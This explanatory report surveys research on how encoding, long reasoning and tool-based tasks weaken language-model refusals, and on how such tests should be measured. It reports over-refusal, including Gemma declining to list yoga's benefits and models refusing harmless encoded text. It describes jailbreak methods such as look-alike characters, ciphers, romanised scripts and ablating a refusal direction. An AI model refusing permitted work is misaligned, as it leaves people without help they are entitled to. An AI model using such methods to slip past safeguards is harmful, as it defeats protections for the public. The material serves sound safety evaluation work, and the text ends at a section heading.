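# Whether safety refusals survive when a language model is decoding text or working through a multi-step task

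## What happens when a language model refuses, and what counts as a secondary task?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what someone asked. Developers want refusals when an answer would help someone do harm. Refusing a harmless request is an error called over-refusal.

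Chat models usually refuse harmful requests made in plain words. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave 100 such requests to 13 openly available chat models, which refused nearly all of them. Models refuse less reliably when they must also do something else, such as decode the text of the request, solve a puzzle or run a long job with software tools. A secondary task is anything the model must do besides judging and answering the request. Why secondary tasks affect refusal is still partly unknown, but the candidate explanations all involve how a model computes its next word.

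### From tokens to an answer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list at every token position and adds the result back to the list. The lists at a given layer are called the model's activations.

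Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express this as a sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. The activation at any layer equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Because the activation is a sum, a researcher can subtract one component or add more of it, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the answer changes.

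Multi-layer perceptrons do part of the adding, and they process each position by itself. Attention heads do the rest. They carry information from one position to another, and each layer has many of them side by side. For every position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The weight with which position $t$ draws on position $s$ is

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

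where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $q_t \cdot k_s$ is a score for how well the key at $s$ matches the query at $t$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the differences between them. The division makes the weights add up to one. This operation is the softmax. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights and adds the result, after one more learned transformation, to the activation at $t$. Positions after $t$ get no weight, because the model masks them. "Attention" in this literature means these weights, and nothing like awareness in a person.

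Since the weights add up to one, giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for the rest. Suppose a request takes up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token text. If a head scores every token alike, the request gets 1% of the weight. If the request's tokens score 5 points higher than the rest, they get about 60%, because $e^5$ is about 148. In a 20,000-token text, the same 5-point advantage gives them about 13%. A longer text can therefore reduce the request's share, but a large enough score advantage can offset this. Even a large share would be weak evidence that the request's tokens affected the output, since Barez and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

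After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token, selects one, and runs through all the layers again with that token included. It cannot delete what it has written. It can also work out an intermediate fact within a single run, without writing it down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". They found an intermediate pattern of activity for Texas inside the model, and when they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". It is harder to say how often this happens, because their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

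### Training and the refusal direction

A model fresh from pretraining, the first phase in which it learns to predict text, has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version to none. Developers usually produce this difference in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Both steps shift the probabilities of tokens rather than installing a list of forbidden subjects, and Qi and colleagues found that the shift is mainly in the first few tokens of the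 answer.

Arditi and colleagues looked for what this training leaves behind in the activations. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. Then they averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

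Here $h(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$ at one layer and position, $H$ is the harmful set and $B$ the harmless set. Whatever the two sets share cancels, so $r$ points in the direction of their average difference. Each combination of layer and position yields a candidate vector, and the researchers used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to choose the most effective one as the refusal direction.

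A difference between averages may not affect a model's behavior, so the researchers tested whether $r$ causes refusal. When they subtracted the part of every activation that points along $r$, models that had refused almost every request on the harmful list began to comply, at sizes from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added $r$ instead, models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

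The direction is therefore a cause of refusal, but it is less clear what it represents. The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so the subtraction cannot separate harm from refusal, and Arditi and colleagues allow that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". One way around this is to compare prompts grouped by whether the model refused them, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does.

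There is more than one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and related responses, from turning down hate speech to replying that a question is too vague. The cosine similarity between two of these directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect. Models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how they phrased the refusals. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, models still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were vague or beyond their abilities. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose work is reviewed in *Minionese* (2026),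 found families of directions that can each control refusal.

Removing the refusal direction also works less well in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that removal increased harmful compliance less reliably in these models and typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Researchers can measure and adjust the refusal direction, but it is not the whole mechanism behind refusal.

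### What a probe can show

A probe takes less computation and leaves the model's activations unchanged. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from those activations. Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies each number in a layer's activation by a learned weight, sums the results and bases its prediction on the total. If it does well on examples outside its training set, that layer contains information that can be used to predict the property.

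A probe can succeed by picking up a feature that merely accompanies harm in the test data, rather than harm itself. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem with a "harm direction", which it computed as a difference of means at the last token of the instruction, without training a probe. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the readings. A researcher who saw only the readings might have concluded that the model was judging harm, when much of the signal came from how the sentences ended.

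Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same probe on random labels and counting only how much better it does on the real ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that the probe's complexity matters too, since an elaborate classifier may itself compute the property. A linear probe's failure proves little, because the information may be present in a form that a linear rule cannot extract.

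The most important limit of a probe is that it can find information in a layer that later layers don't use. To learn whether the model's answer depends on that information, a researcher has to remove or swap it and see whether the output changes. Whether the answer depends on it matters a great deal when explaining why a model failed to refuse, but may not matter when the probe serves as an alarm, which only has to go off at the right time.

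### Three kinds of secondary task

An encoded request keeps its meaning but changes its written form, for example by using another script or substituted characters. If someone sends a question about watering tomatoes as a letter-substitution puzzle, the model has two tasks: decoding the question and answering it. The word "tomatoes" does not appear in the input tokens, so if the model represents it at all, it does so in its activations or in text it writes while decoding. Recovery is the model's ability to identify the meaning when asked for it directly.

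When a task requires long reasoning, the request stays in plain words, but a lot of text can separate it from the answer. A reasoning model asked to seat 40 wedding guests so that no feuding relatives share a table may write pages before it proposes a plan. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a chat model without a chain of thought has to decide whether to refuse by the first token of its answer, while a reasoning model can decide at any point in its reasoning.

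In a long task with tools, the model takes actions as well as writing text. For example, an assistant that processes a month of travel receipts opens files, looks up exchange rates, fills in a spreadsheet and emails the total to the accounts department. Much of the text it reads comes from files and programs rather than the user, and a harmful request could arrive at the start, halfway through or inside a document that the model opens. Whether the model has refused may depend on what it does, because a written apology achieves little if the model has sent the harmful email. These kinds of task often overlap, because a model that uses tools usually reasons between steps and may have to decode a file along the way.

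### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was an early systematic attempt to explain why safety training fails. It studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and proposed two causes.

They called the first one "competing objectives." Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims mostly agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, and the model may then act unsafely. In ordinary text, a refusal seldom follows a willing opening, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

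Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can learn to do something, such as read an unusual encoding, without ever having seen a refusal in that form. A test with encoded requests supports this. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave unclear responses 91% of the time, mostly because it could not read the text. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses and answered about a third of the harmful requests. Its greater ability had created a vulnerability that the weaker model did not have, and Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix it.

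The two explanations imply different remedies. Safety training on more kinds of input should help if the problem is coverage, but it would not resolve a conflict between objectives. Wei and colleagues presented both explanations as hypotheses, which they could confirm only indirectly because the models were proprietary. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated them as a prominent hypothesis about a poorly understood problem, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation. Neither explanation identifies where in the computation a refusal is lost.

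### Where refusal could fail

The first of four places to look for the cause of a missing refusal is the model's understanding of the request. The model may never work out what the request means, and then it has nothing to refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's unclear responses are examples. They are not refusals, but they give no help either, so a fall in the refusal rate can overstate the danger.

The model can also recover the meaning of an encoded request too late to trigger a refusal. Within a single forward pass, the meaning of an encoded word might emerge only in layers after those that normally turn signs of harm into a refusal. Or the model might decode the request piece by piece as it writes, so that the harmful part appears only after the opening tokens of the answer, where refusal training has most of its effect.

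In dilution, the meaning is available in time, but the components that produce refusal draw too little on it. Arditi and colleagues measured something close to this in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. They examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. When certain text was added to a request, those heads shifted their attention from the request to the added text, and the refusal signal fell to about the level of a harmless request. Random text of the same length left the signal high, so the extra length did not cause this drop. The evidence comes from one model and one piece of added text.

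Or the model may recognise the harm and answer anyway, because something overrides the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the request's last token still resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. These similarities could partly reflect how the requests end, which is the problem that the 71 training runs exposed. The paper's intervention is better evidence. The researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at no. The accepted requests in the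 earlier comparison of activations involved no secondary task, so a model can fail in this way without one.

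## How is refusal measured when a request is encoded?

Most tests of refusal under encoding start from a list of harmful requests in plain words. Researchers encode each request and put it into a template, a fixed text with a notice that the request is encoded and an instruction to work with it. They then count how often the model refuses. Many papers count the opposite outcome and call it the attack success rate:

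$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ harmful requests, $y_i$ is the model's response, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a person, a search for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model.

A high refusal rate on this test has two possible causes. The model may have decoded the request, recognised the harm and declined, or it may decline everything in that format, including an encoded question about watering tomatoes. The test contains no harmless requests, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

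Few researchers have included harmless encoded requests as controls. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the request. Only one, by Handa and colleagues (2025), reported how often models wrongly treated harmless encoded text as unsafe, and the figure reached 40% for one model. Wei and colleagues had tried a harmless control in 2023, but it was a single question.

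### The harm gap

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing comparison on four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Mistral-7B, and Tülu-3-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. If the harmless requests had been on unrelated themes, a model could have scored well by reacting to the subject rather than the harm. The researchers encoded the requests by replacing some letters with look-alike characters. They then had another language model decide which responses were refusals, and told it to include responses that only repeated the request or were unrelated to it.

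The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on the matched harmless ones:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often.

| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: encoded | Harmless: plain | Harmless: encoded | Gap: plain | Gap: encoded |
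|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In plain text, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests is nearly the same for Llama (0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82) and Qwen (0.92 − 0.11 = 0.81). Under the encoding, Llama's gap falls to 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00, while Qwen's falls to 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61. Judged only on harmful requests, Llama would seem slightly safer (0.99 against 0.91), although its refusals no longer depend on whether the request is harmful.

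The four models' refusal rates for harmful requests span a range of 0.57 in plain text but only 0.08 under the encoding. Even identical models would differ a little by chance, so Zhang and colleagues simulated four such models answering the same 100 encoded requests. The typical range was 0.04, and 95% of the simulations had a range of 0.07 or less. The observed 0.08 is therefore probably a real difference, but it is too small to rank the models by. For harmless requests, the range is wider under the encoding (0.69) than in plain text (0.15).

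A test without harmless requests would be most misleading for Mistral. Encoding raises its refusal of harmful requests from 0.38 to 0.91, which alone would suggest that the model had become safer. But its refusal of harmless requests also rises, from 0.01 to 0.63. The gap between the two goes from 0.37 to 0.28, a change within the margin of error, while the gap clearly shrinks for the other three models.

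These results don't establish why the gap shrinks. Refusal of harmful requests is already near its maximum under the encoding, so the gap may shrink simply because refusal of harmless requests rises toward the same level. Whatever the reason, we can learn little about the model from its refusal rate on harmful requests, which barely changed even when successive stages of training widened Tülu's gap.

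A small gap does not prove that the model behaves badly. Few legitimate users write in look-alike characters, so a developer might reasonably decide to refuse all such text. That argument is much weaker for other unusual forms of writing. Bin Safi (2026) points out in *Recoverable but Unused* that speakers of Arabic and Hindi routinely write in Latin letters online, and that a model that refused everything in that form would be useless to them.

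### The effect of the template

An encoded test changes the characters in a request and adds the template. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a third condition that put requests in ordinary letters inside the same template. Each cell below gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
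|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83 | 0.93 − 0.11 = 0.82 | 0.96 − 0.16 = 0.80 | 0.37 − 0.01 = 0.36 |
| Template only | 0.99 − 0.83 = 0.16 | 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80 | 0.98 − 0.46 = 0.52 | 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 |
| Template and encoding | 0.98 − 0.99 = −0.01 | 0.88 − 0.33 = 0.55 | 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43 | 0.91 − 0.64 = 0.27 |

The template alone removes most of Llama's gap. Llama refuses 83% of harmless requests in unencoded English once the template surrounds them. The template also accounts for 0.28 of Tülu's 0.37 loss. It makes almost no difference for Qwen, whose loss comes from the encoding. Mistral's gap widens with the template and narrows with the encoding, but its template-only figure is uncertain because 38% of its responses in that condition repeated the request, and the researchers could not tell empty repetition from normal quotation.

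If a paper compared only plain text with the full encoded test, Llama's entire loss would appear to come from the encoding. However, the template-only condition includes a false notice about an encoding, and the experiment does not rule out that a model might react to that mismatch.

These figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a separate run. The models always output their most probable next token, yet only 12% to 58% of responses were identical when the researchers repeated a run. Most of the changes cancelled out, and the harm gap moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

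### Checking that the model can read the request

A harm gap of zero means something different when the model cannot decode the text. When Zhang and colleagues asked Mistral to decode and restate requests in one of the other encodings, it succeeded on none of them. The judge counted 100% refusals on both the harmful and the harmless set. The resulting gap of zero would match Llama's, but only Llama could read its encoded requests and so judge whether they were harmful.

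Researchers have to measure recovery on both harmful and harmless requests. If a model decodes 90% of the harmful requests but only 50% of the harmless ones, and refuses whatever it cannot read, the gap between its refusal rates on the two sets will shrink even if it judges harm perfectly in everything it decodes. Zhang and colleagues at first measured recovery only on harmful requests and corrected this after a reader asked about it. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, the two recovery rates differed by no more than 0.02. The exception was Tülu with look-alike characters, which decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones. That difference could account for at most 0.10 of the 0.34 drop in Tülu's refusal gap.

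When a test asks a model to restate harmful text, a refusal can look like a failure to read it. Bin Safi avoids this problem with tests that measure comprehension without collecting a response.

Of the seven encodings that Zhang and colleagues tried, only two passed their checks on more than one model: the look-alike characters and an alphabet of styled letters. The styled letters gave quite different results from the look-alike characters: Llama's gap was 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 instead of zero, Qwen's was 0.86 − 0.09 = 0.77, close to its plain-text value, and Tülu's was 0.44 − 0.06 = 0.38. Poor decoding probably doesn't explain the difference, since all three models decoded both encodings well. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that the loss depends on the combination of model and encoding.

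Refusal rates on harmful requests are not always close together either. Among the three models that can read the styled letters, they range from 0.44 to 0.86, so a test with only harmful requests would tell the models apart. It would still rank Llama above Tülu, although Tülu has the larger gap. But Tülu's gap of 0.38 does not reveal that it failed to refuse more than half of the harmful requests, so the gap is useful only alongside the two rates it comes from.

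### Refusing to decrypt and refusing to write harm

A model can also do too much or too little at different points in an encoded task. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, separated two of these points by asking models only to decrypt text, not to act on it. The correct output of a decryption is known exactly, so the researchers could score it without a judge. They encrypted harmless passages, harmful instructions and the openings of harmful answers. With $P$ as the average decryption score on each kind of text, they computed two differences:

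$$\Delta_{\text{instruction}} = P_{\text{harmless}} - P_{\text{harmful instructions}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{response}} = P_{\text{harmless}} - P_{\text{harmful answers}}$$

They treat a large drop on instructions as over-refusal, because restating a harmful question does not answer it. They consider a large drop on harmful answers desirable, because the decrypted text would itself be harmful output. The measure tests whether a model holds back when the harm is in its own output, even if whoever encrypted the answer already has it.

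The table shows the share of texts that three models from 2024 decrypted exactly, averaged over four simple ciphers.

| Model | Harmless | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers | Drop on instructions | Drop on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

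Claude held back on both kinds of harmful text, while GPT-4o barely held back on either. But a drop in exact matches isn't necessarily a refusal. On one cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 0.90 for harmless passages to 0.58 for harmful instructions, while a score for overlapping words fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so many of the failed decodings must have been nearly correct. On two other ciphers, both scores fell by about a third, as they would if Claude had refused outright. Some of the drop may also reflect differences in difficulty, because the harmless passages came from news, literature and other sources that did not match the harmful texts in subject. The harm gap uses two matched sets of requests but, unlike these scores, needs a judge.

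The two measures are useful for comparing safety filters. Maskey and colleagues added Llama Guard, a separate classifier from Meta that screens inputs or outputs, to GPT-4o. When Llama Guard read only the encrypted input, GPT-4o still decrypted 41% of the harmful instructions, about as many as without it. When Llama Guard also read the output, that figure fell to 5%, and decryption of harmful answers fell to 12%, with no loss on harmless passages. The output is in plain text, so Llama Guard does not have to decode it. By the researchers' own standard, however, blocking the decrypted instructions is over-refusal.

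A guard model can also flag a harmless request because its text is disguised. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a test on Russian text in which its guard model wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 unaltered harmless requests (1.6%) and 500 of 3,599 harmless requests with altered spelling or wording (13.9%).

### How automatic judges mislead

All tests that collect free-form answers depend on how those answers are judged. The most common error is to treat every response that is not a refusal as harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for an attack on GPT-4 that translates requests into a language with few speakers. The responses they got were mostly vague or incoherent. They measured the error by having five people rate 1,361 responses to various attacks on a scale from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful.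 Scoring responses by searching for refusal phrases overstated the average rating by 0.484.

Their alternative also scores how useful the answer is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale those two ratings to 0–1. An answer with 3 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375. A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling, uninformative answer. This judge overstated the human ratings by only 0.012. Its scores depend on which text it is given. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave it only the final answers of reasoning models, so harmful detail in a chain of thought would not have counted.

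This error is especially likely when requests are encoded. Souly and colleagues applied the same attacks to harmless exam questions and found that those that best suppressed refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's scores. They noticed the loss of quality particularly with unusual encodings. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore overstate the danger most when the secondary task is hardest.

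Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an extreme example with requests translated into little-used languages. Of 150 combinations of request and model, a keyword search counted 144 (96.0%) as successful jailbreaks, while a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the responses, and in 31 of them the model had completed only the secondary task, translating the request back into English.

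A language model asked for a yes-or-no verdict on harm is not necessarily reliable. When Zhang and colleagues tried such a judge on responses to plain harmless requests, it labeled 61% to 70% of the responses as successful attacks, so they left attack success rates out of their results.

The measured refusal rate depends heavily on how off-topic answers are counted. Bin Safi sorted 12,000 responses from ten open models into four outcomes. When the models received harmful Arabic requests in Latin letters, 25.4% of their responses were refusals, 5.0% were on topic, 64.2% were off topic and 5.5% were unusable. If every response other than a refusal counted as a successful attack, the attack success rate would be about 75%. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues used, off-topic answers would count as refusals, and the refusal rate would be about 90%. Across all the requests, a second judge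 found specific harmful content in only 116 of the 548 on-topic answers, so counting every on-topic answer as harmful would overstate the harm almost fivefold.

Llama's 0.99 partly reflects a failure to engage with requests, which is a different problem for a developer to fix than refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues had two other language models relabel a sample of responses, and these classed 49% and 63% of the supposed refusals as repetition or irrelevance. Leaving out the repetitions hardly changed the harm gap with look-alike characters, so repetition does not appear to explain that gap.

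The token limit on responses also affects the measurement. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that it could change attack success rates by up to 30% when the judge searched for fixed phrases. A low limit can cut off a late refusal, or end an answer before it reaches anything harmful. Encoding probably makes this worse, since a model that first writes out the decoded request has fewer tokens left for the answer. Mazeika and colleagues settled on 512 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues used the same limit. Bin Safi used 96 for the main results and checked some of them at 256.

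More attempts also raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, that chance is $1 - (1-p)^K$ for $K$ attempts. With $p = 0.01$, it is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any disguise. At least one response counted as a success for every request under the keyword search, for half of them under the StrongREJECT criteria, and for about 42% in an informal reading by hand. An encoded test that keeps the best of several attempts therefore needs a plain-text baseline with the same number of attempts.

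Different judges can disagree about which of two models is more vulnerable. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. When they labelled the responses by hand, they found little difference between the models. One automatic judge rated the older model as more vulnerable, while another chose the newer one, partly because this second judge counted refusals that mentioned bombs as successful attacks.

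Agreement among judges is not a safe substitute for human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with people's ratings of attacked models' outputs. The judges did little better than chance and sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict. The sample contained 6,642 labelled responses, all of which another judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the easy refusals, so accuracy should be higher on ordinary test data. The paper suggests correcting the success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. For example, a reported rate of 60% becomes 30% if half of the judge's flags are correct.

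### A checklist for a sound test

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable when they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and both estimates are accurate. The following steps apply these conditions to encoded requests.

1. Define refusal and harm before the test. Sort responses into refusals, on-topic answers, off-topic text and unusable text, and judge the harm of the on-topic answers separately.
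2. Send harmful requests and matched harmless ones through the same encoding. Report both refusal rates with the harm gap.
3. Repeat both sets in plain text and in the template without the encoding.
4. Measure recovery on both sets, and do not interpret the harm gap for an encoding that the model cannot read.
5. Use several encodings before drawing a conclusion about encoding in general.
6. Keep the response limit, sampling settings and number of attempts the same in every condition, and report them.
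7. Compare the judge with human labels on responses to encoded requests. Also give it the three awkward cases that Mazeika and colleagues use: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text that answers a different request.
8. Publish the judge's prompt, version and cut-off. In one comparison by Wan and colleagues, the same ratings on a 1-to-5 scale gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cut-off of 3 and 1.3% with a cut-off of 5.
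9. Save the verdict on every request in every condition. Zhang and colleagues kept individual verdicts only for encoded requests, so their estimates of the template's effect have wider margins of error than necessary.
10. Choose encodings and thresholds on one set of requests and report results on another. Zhang and colleagues used the same 200 requests for both, and their findings still need a test on new ones.

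## Does the model understand the encoded request it fails to refuse?

Changing the written form of a harmful request often makes a model less likely to refuse it, and researchers explain this in two ways. Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model understands the request but its safety training does not carry over to the new form. The other explanation is that the model does not understand the text, so it does not recognise the request as harmful.

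If the model understands the request but fails to refuse, it should give harmful help, whereas if it doesn't understand, it should write something irrelevant. The remedies also differ, because safety training in more scripts won't help a model that can't read the request. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for guard models. A guard that recognizes the harm but lets it through needs a better decision rule, which wouldn't help a guard that never recognized the harm.

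There is some evidence that models fail to recognize the harm in encoded requests, and some that they recognize it but still don't refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models harmful requests in 23 languages. Average refusal was 87.9% in languages with plenty of web text, such as German, and 43.9% in languages with little, such as Burmese. Yet a harmfulness direction in the models' activations, computed from the well-covered languages, still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, so many of the missing refusals can't be due to a complete failure to register harm. The refusal rates don't measure how much harmful help the other answers gave.

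*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in two models that handle images and text. In languages that the models knew well, such as English, 24% to 33% of their answers to harmful questions were unsafe. For one of them, PALO, the figure was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. But PALO rarely refused in those languages either. Instead, it described pictures that did not exist, repeated filler text or changed the subject. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) similarly attributes low attack success rates in several local-language models to a failure to engage with the request. *AfriGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, gives a low safety rating to answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent or off topic.

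Inferring understanding from a model's answer is risky. Researchers who count a refusal as a sign that the model understood can't use the same refusals to test whether models refuse what they understand. Bin Safi therefore measured understanding separately from the answers.

### What the models wrote instead of refusing

The experiment tested ten open chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests in six written forms: Arabic, Hindi and English, each in its usual form and an encoded one. The encoded Arabic uses Latin letters as people do online, without a fixed standard, so a model can read it only if its training data contained enough of it. The encoded Hindi follows a published standard for writing the language in Latin letters, which makes it easy to check a conversion back. The encoded English replaces some letters with other characters, and poor knowledge of the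 language would not explain failures on it.

The table gives the full breakdown of the 12,000 responses, as labelled by a language model, in percent and averaged over the ten models.

| Written form | Refusal | On topic | Off topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, usual script | 93.2 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arabic, Latin letters | 25.4 | 5.0 | 64.2 | 5.5 |
| Hindi, usual script | 92.5 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
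| Hindi, Latin letters | 31.8 | 8.7 | 57.5 | 2.1 |
| English, usual letters | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| English, substituted characters | 47.8 | 0.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 |

Encoding lowers the refusal rate by 50 to 68 percentage points, and off-topic text replaces nearly all of the lost refusals. On-topic answers become more common only in Hindi, by 3 points.

Only 116 of the on-topic answers, or 1.0% of all responses, contained specific harmful content. The figures for individual models imply that 50 of these came from the 6,000 encoded requests and 66 from the 6,000 ordinary ones. Encoding therefore removed most of the refusals without increasing the number of harmful answers. If safety training simply depended on a request's written form, the encoded requests should have produced many more harmful answers.

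A model can fail to refuse most encoded requests and still rarely give a harmful answer. *Minionese* reports a 99% attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B for Hindi in Latin letters, counting every coherent response that its judge did not class as a refusal. Bin Safi tested the same model on requests from the same public collection, though with a different judge and possibly a different spelling. The model refused only 9% of the encoded Hindi requests, roughly in line with the *Minionese* figure. But only 25.5% of its responses were on topic, and 4.5% contained specific harmful content, the highest share for any combination of model and encoding tested.

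The labels are less reliable for Arabic in Latin letters, where they matter most, than for ordinary Arabic. A second language model checked whether responses engaged with the request, either by refusing it or by answering on topic. It agreed with the main judge in 77% of cases for Arabic in Latin letters, compared with 95% for ordinary Arabic. This much disagreement could shift the percentages by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a rise in off-topic text from 1.2% to 64.2%.

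The 96-token limit on responses is a more serious concern. In a rerun with a 256-token limit, 11 of 750 responses (1.5%) contained specific harmful content. But the rerun covered only five of the models and left out Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest rates of harmful content for encoded Arabic and encoded Hindi respectively.

### Testing recovery without asking for an answer

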